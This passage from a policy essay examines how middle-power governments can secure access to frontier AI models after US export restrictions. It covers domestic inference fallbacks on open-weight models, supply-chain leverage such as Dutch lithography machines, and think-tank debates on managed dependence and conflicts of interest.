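So any guarantee has to come from the supplier's government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states ask for published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Governments already make similar arrangements for energy and defence supplies. The exemptions of 26 June show that Commerce can name approved users when it wants to. A treaty or standing licence could name an ally's hospitals or cyber-defence agency in advance.

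Such a guarantee would be stronger than a company's promise, though a government can break its word in an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. The US kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and European countries paid for their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

### When the supplier decides for itself

A company can also limit access without a government order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. It declined to submit the model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, though it gave similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part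 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Contracts are more useful here, because a company can bind itself. Britain could have asked for a right to test each new model as part of a wider deal, and a non-interruption clause could stop a supplier from withdrawing a model for commercial reasons. A clause obliging a company to release a model it thought unsafe would be much harder to get, and most governments probably should not want one. The November pause affected only the models customers expected to get next, not those they already had, but that matters to a country whose strategy assumes steady access to frontier models.

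### Running a model at home

In addition to contracts, the institute advises governments to build enough domestic capacity for inference (running a trained model rather than training one) to keep health care, courts, border control and national security working during "global outages, export-control disputes or vendor policy shifts". That list covers both the June order and the supplier decisions that followed it. The events support this part of the institute's advice best.

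Suppose a border agency uses a foreign model to summarise case files. As a fallback, it stores the weights of an open model on its own machines and keeps enough chips in a domestic data centre to run it. When the foreign model stops responding, the agency's software sends the files to the local one. The summaries may get worse, but the agency keeps working. Woodward and Rogoyski advise testing this switch regularly and not relying on someone else's hosted service to reach the open model, because a government can close that too.

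Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the order came in June, so hardly any public service could have depended on it, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or use GPT-5.5. The order showed that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight, but not what would happen to a country that lost every American model at once.

The order also showed that who can switch a model off matters more than where it runs. The institute suggests that governments could use "secure domestic deployments offered by industry" instead of open-weight models for sensitive work. But companies that used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. A closed model in a local data centre is a fallback only if the government can keep running it without the supplier's cooperation or permission.

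Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic inference for government and critical infrastructure at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs single-digit millions more, and a staff able to test and run the systems costs tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the final cost depends heavily on how many people the system must serve. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for one installation of its open-weight model Kimi K3, and a whole government would probably need several installations.

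A richer state such as Britain can buy some computing capacity of its own. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public compute twentyfold by 2030, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 or more for a frontier training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is chiefly diplomatic. That seems right for routine public services but is less clear for cyber defence, where the quality of the fallback matters more.

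### How good is the fallback?

The best evidence on this is the July 2026 test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, by British and American government institutes. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a browser engine, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

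The institutes tested the closed models with some safeguards turned off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Open models have also improved since July, so these figures probably understate what a country could run at home now. The gap can disappear on easier tasks. Kimi K2.7, an older Moonshot model, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report.

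### Could governments restrict open models too?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so access to them depends on two governments. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models, perhaps after someone used one of their existing models to attack Chinese targets. Washington could restrict the use of Chinese models by American companies and allies. In July 2026, after reports that the administration was considering such restrictions, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to it in defence of open models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week.

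Neither government can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded, so stored weights are safer than any access agreement. American restrictions could still make them harder to use, for example if a ministry relied on an American cloud company to host the model. A stored model also does not improve unless somebody trains it further. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from eighteen months earlier. If new open releases stopped, a country could keep running its old model while attackers moved on to much better ones.

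## Where would a middle power's leverage come from, and what do critics say?

In his foreword to "Sovereignty in the Age of AI", Blair writes that countries indispensable to one part of the AI ecosystem "gain leverage across it, even if they do not control it all". He suggests data, specialised models, regulatory standards, energy and talent as places to start. If he is right, a middle power (a country with real economic or diplomatic weight, other than the United States or China) has something to bargain with when a supplier's government threatens its access.

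The paper does not test this claim. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) examined it for the same institute three months later in *Technological Chokepoints*, and they are much more cautious than Blair.

A leverage point is something that others need and cannot easily replace. A government can use one in a dispute over AI only if there are few or no rival suppliers, finding a replacement would take longer than the dispute, and the government can withstand the consequences of carrying out its threat. Sim and colleagues score the first two conditions under "exposure". Most middle powers struggle to meet the third, including the one with the best leverage point.

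### Dutch lithography machines

No middle power has a product that is scarcer or takes longer to replace than the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. These machines print the finest circuits onto chips, and no other company makes them. ASML sells about 40 of its most advanced machines a year, at prices that start around $220 million. Nikon and Canon have stopped trying to compete, and a new rival would need years to master the lasers, optics and vacuum systems.

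But withholding the machines would be very risky for the Dutch government. ASML has so few major customers that losing one of its main markets could ruin it. The Netherlands also depends on the US for defence and for access to a financial system that Washington largely controls, so the US could retaliate in areas where the Dutch have no leverage. An embargo would also give buyers a reason to develop substitutes, as American export controls did in China. So far, influence has mostly run from the US to the Netherlands. Sim and colleagues point out that American security policy has at times shaped Dutch decisions about which machines ASML may sell.

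A Dutch embargo would also be hard to target at Washington, because Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips and would be hit first. It would be slow, too, because chip factories would keep running on the machines they already have. Withholding new machines would slow the growth of chip supply over months or years, whereas the US order of June 2026 cut off two models in a day and was over in less than three weeks. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster, but would damage ASML's relations with its customers even more.

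The June order is a rough test of Blair's claim. It covered every foreign national, so Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean users lost access even though American AI companies cannot do without their countries' machines and chips. Being indispensable in one layer therefore gave these countries no automatic protection in another. But the episode doesn't show that a threat to withhold supplies would have failed, because none of their governments is known to have made one.

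Sim and colleagues recommend that a country in the Netherlands' position keep its leverage within alliances and treat it as a deterrent. This is sensible, but a deterrent works only if the other side believes the country might use it, and the US government knows well why the Dutch hold back.

China's dominance in rare earths gives it usable leverage. It mined about 60% of the world's supply in 2024 and has a near-monopoly on processing, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). When China restricted exports, the effect on American industry was abrupt. Beijing later suspended some of the controls, but Tanner and colleagues think it could easily reinstate them, having seen that they work. China could withstand the dispute because it has a huge home market and does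 not rely on the US for its defence. A middle power can copy China's investment in a scarce input, but not its size or military independence.

### Cheap power and cold weather

Most countries have no company like ASML. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that energy-rich countries use cheap electricity to attract data centres. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) adds that the Nordic countries have cool climates suited to green data centres and could coordinate investment in them.

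These are good reasons to build a data centre in Norway, but they give Norway little leverage. A company that dislikes Norwegian terms can go to Sweden or Finland. If the Nordic countries agreed not to undercut one another, it could still go to Canada. Tanner and colleagues list Canada, the Nordic states, the rest of the EU and the US among the leading places for AI energy. Cheap power can bring a country investment and jobs without giving it any say over who may use a frontier model.

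Forethought, a research organisation, makes a better case for hosting. It proposes that middle powers build secure data centres with frontier AI companies in return for guaranteed access. The companies would gain too, because capacity abroad would strengthen their position against their own government.

Hosting a data centre also gives a country more leverage after it is built. Before construction, the company can choose among many countries, but afterwards it has spent billions on a site it cannot move, so the host can demand better terms. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain and first studied it in mines and oil fields. It applies less well to AI, because the chips lose much of their value within a few years and the next shipment may need an American export licence. The host also gains leverage only over the company, which may be no more able than the host to resist an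 order from Washington.

The United Arab Emirates did turn energy into access, but only as part of a bigger package that few middle powers could match.

Forethought also argues that a country that uses a lot of frontier AI is more costly for AI companies to cut off. That is true, but the country's own losses also grow with use, and probably faster, so heavy use gives it leverage only if it has a fallback. If a hospital system runs on an American model, for example, a cut-off means that the supplier loses its fees, while the hospitals lose a service they need every day.

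### Choosing where to act

Several other think tanks published proposals in 2026. Most share the institute's premise that nearly every country will go on depending on others for AI, but they differ on what a government should do next.

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", which means reducing the risks of dependence through alliances, several suppliers and common standards. They would have a government ask four questions about each layer of AI technology:

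- Would a disruption here hold up the rest of the stack?
- Can the government improve its position within a realistic period, such as three to five years?
- Are there real alternative suppliers?
- If reliance is unavoidable, can contracts, diversification or technical design reduce the exposure?

The second question is the most useful addition to Control, Steer, Depend, because it gives a government a reason to leave a layer alone. Advanced chips are critical and have few suppliers, but most countries could do little to change that in five years, so they should focus on limiting the damage. Public-service software is a better investment if a government can make it portable within that time.

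Sim and colleagues reach a similar result with their own scoring system, which they apply to British cloud computing. Amazon and Microsoft take 70–80% of the revenue in that market, and fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Britain accounts for only about 3% of world demand for cloud services, so it cannot dictate terms alone. Sim and colleagues conclude that Britain should accept the dependence, protect its most sensitive systems and push for common standards. They also warn that interoperability rules cannot free a customer whose software relies on one provider's specialised services. This weakens one of the January paper's main recommendations, though the recommendation still makes sense for systems that a government has yet to build.

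Diversification has limits that neither framework removes. Tanner and colleagues cite India, which uses Nvidia's chips and is exploring others from Google, AMD, Cerebras and SambaNova. Having several suppliers protects India against one company's shortages or price rises, but all five companies are American.

Chatham House instead asks what relationship a middle power should have with the two AI superpowers, and offers four answers. A country can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share resources with other middle powers, or hedge by combining technology from several countries. These options overlap in practice. Chatham House is more open than the Tony Blair Institute about the drawbacks of each. A country that aligns with a superpower depends on that superpower remaining willing and able to supply it. A country that hedges needs skilled staff to make the different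 systems work together, and it may arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels at once.

Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" for countries that align. The government should put the terms in writing, understand what it is giving up, keep enough technical staff to judge the foreign systems, and preserve a way out. The institute would probably agree, but Chatham House says more clearly that a country that aligns loses freedom as well as gaining access.

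It also warns that a country can lose a specialism by selling it. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and many people took the sale as a sign of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block such takeovers. Keeping DeepMind British might have given the country real leverage today. But the company would have needed enormous capital and American-designed chips to stay at the frontier, and it is far from certain that a British owner would have paid for them.

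### Pooling leverage

In *Locked in* (November 2026), the British think tank IPPR doubts that the UK can control a chokepoint alone, even with ambitious reform. It describes one camp that wants Britain to accept dependence and negotiate the best terms available, and another that wants a British technology stack that others depend on. IPPR itself proposes that Britain manage its dependence on American frontier models by joining with other middle powers that can each contribute something substantial. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that middle powers can preserve their agency collectively, though none can match the US or China alone. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help organise this cooperation.

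Middle powers that supply the chip industry could have considerable leverage if they acted together. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking equipment. Together, they could interrupt several stages of production that American AI companies depend on. The US would also find it harder to single out one of them for punishment.

But a coalition's members would still face losses if they used their leverage. All four countries rely on the US for their security, and those with the most leverage would have the most to lose. It is hard to see why the Netherlands would risk ASML's business to restore a British hospital's access to an American model. The members would have to agree in advance on what would trigger a joint response and how to share the losses, and countries like Britain would have to contribute something the others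 want. IPPR recognises this in its emphasis on contributing real capability, but a coalition that can credibly threaten to withhold chips is a much bigger step than one that shares research or buys computing power together.

### When leverage matters most

The value of a chokepoint also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, describes four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap alternatives (the "frontier premium"). The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

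In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies have systems that nobody can copy, and the US has the means and the motive to restrict them. Even chosen partners may lose access. Less than two weeks before the June order, Anthropic had extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen countries. Winter-Levy and his co-authors conclude that supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in those most dangerous for middle powers.

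This supports Blair's advice to build strengths, but not his confidence that they will bring influence across the whole stack. The Carnegie study adds a reason to start early. Taiwan was investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how much AI would depend on them.

Sim and colleagues suggest that quantum computing may offer the European Union a similar opening. No single design dominates yet, and Europe already has strong suppliers of cooling systems, lasers and precision equipment. Germany has ordered a €67 million quantum computer from the British company Universal Quantum and secured control of the resulting intellectual property. Such investments may fail, but they cost less than trying to take over a mature industry. Sim and colleagues do not expect large, reliable quantum computers before 2030.

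The frontier premium varies by task, which complicates the four scenarios. Closed models were well ahead of Kimi K3 at attacking software in July 2026, but an open model may be good enough for translating documents or sorting case files. A government can therefore face Chokepoint World in cyber defence and a much milder scenario in its tax office, and it needs bargaining power mainly for cyber defence.

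### Managed dependence as a failure

ai@cam (2025), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, used the term "managed dependence" for the outcome Britain should avoid. Its brief appeared in November 2025, two months before the institute's paper, so it criticises British policy and not the paper itself. The brief, which the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) also carries, argues that Britain invests in infrastructure and research without connecting them to industrial policy and procurement. Foreign companies then gain much of the benefit, and public spending deepens the dependence it was supposed to reduce.

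The institute can reply that the Cambridge brief describes taker dependence, whereas the institute recommends maker dependence. This is fair in principle, but the January paper has no test for telling the two apart. The institute's later work has also moved closer to the Cambridge usage. Sim and colleagues reserve "managed dependence" for technologies where a country is highly exposed and has "little room for manoeuvre", so the term describes making the best of a bad position when a government has no better options.

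Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, was harsher in October 2026, calling "middle power leverage" vassalage. She was replying to Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, not to the institute, but her objection applies to any strategy in which a country bargains for access that somebody else can withdraw.

Leicht has argued that ordinary trade is enough while AI remains mostly civilian, because both sides gain from it. As AI becomes more important to security, he expects countries to need nearly the best systems to defend against AI-powered attacks, while the states that control those systems start to guard them. He therefore argues that middle powers need strategic leverage as well as trade. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their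 governments and economies.

The dispute depends largely on whether Europe could build good enough systems of its own. Bargaining with Washington would be a poor substitute for such systems, but if Europe couldn't build them, refusing to bargain would leave it with worse technology and no more influence. Present evidence favours Leicht's case for the next few years, at least in cyber defence.

Caffarra's word still describes a real danger. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", and the country did win substantial concessions. But two of its leading AI companies must become American or reapply to keep their privileged access to chips, so the US seems to be setting terms more than negotiating with an equal.

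### Building instead of bargaining

Other critics would put public money into technology that Britain can keep. The Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, wants it spent on open technology. The head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wants British AI that nobody abroad can switch off.

Both proposals have an advantage over an access agreement, which may leave the customer with nothing when it ends. Open software and the people who learned to run it remain. If Washington banned further chip exports, Britain would face trouble only when its machines needed replacing.

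The best reply is that public ownership does not guarantee a good product. UKCloud, a British-owned cloud company, collapsed, and the combined market share of European and other allied cloud providers fell from about 26% in 2017 to 10%, according to Sim and colleagues. But these examples count most strongly against building a rival to Amazon's cloud. Running an open model for essential services is a far smaller project, and the institute recommends it. The disagreement is over how much to spend on that before paying for foreign access. The case for spending more has grown stronger since June.

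### The institute's interests

Critics can also point out that four of the seven outside experts the Tony Blair Institute thanks in the paper work for Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic, which all sell the technology that the institute tells governments to secure. The institute has also received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments.

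These links are a reason to read the advice carefully. AI companies benefit when a government signs a multi-year access agreement instead of building its own systems. Two Microsoft employees are listed in the acknowledgements of "Sovereignty in the Age of AI", which praises the company's Kenyan data centre without mentioning that the project had stalled. There is no evidence that the two employees influenced that passage, but a reviewer with no connection to Microsoft might have questioned it.

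Other parts of the paper would be awkward for its donors and reviewers. It criticises technology companies for selling "sovereignty as a service", which it says can deepen dependence while giving the appearance of control. The interoperability rules it proposes would also make it harder for cloud companies to keep customers.

The institute is not unusual in having ties to technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC fund Brookings, and all but TSMC also fund CEPS. Tanner and colleagues disclose this funding at the front of their report and state that donations did not influence their findings. The institute's chokepoints paper thanks people from the quantum companies ORCA Computing and Oxford Quantum Circuits and recommends that governments buy quantum technology early.

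The institute's interests do not make its argument against self-sufficiency wrong. Readers can check the concentration of chip production and the cost of training a frontier model against independent sources. Those interests matter more where the paper relies on judgement, such as how likely a supplier is to cut off a customer or how much domestic capacity is enough. A government should get a second opinion on those questions from someone who neither sells AI nor takes money from those who do.
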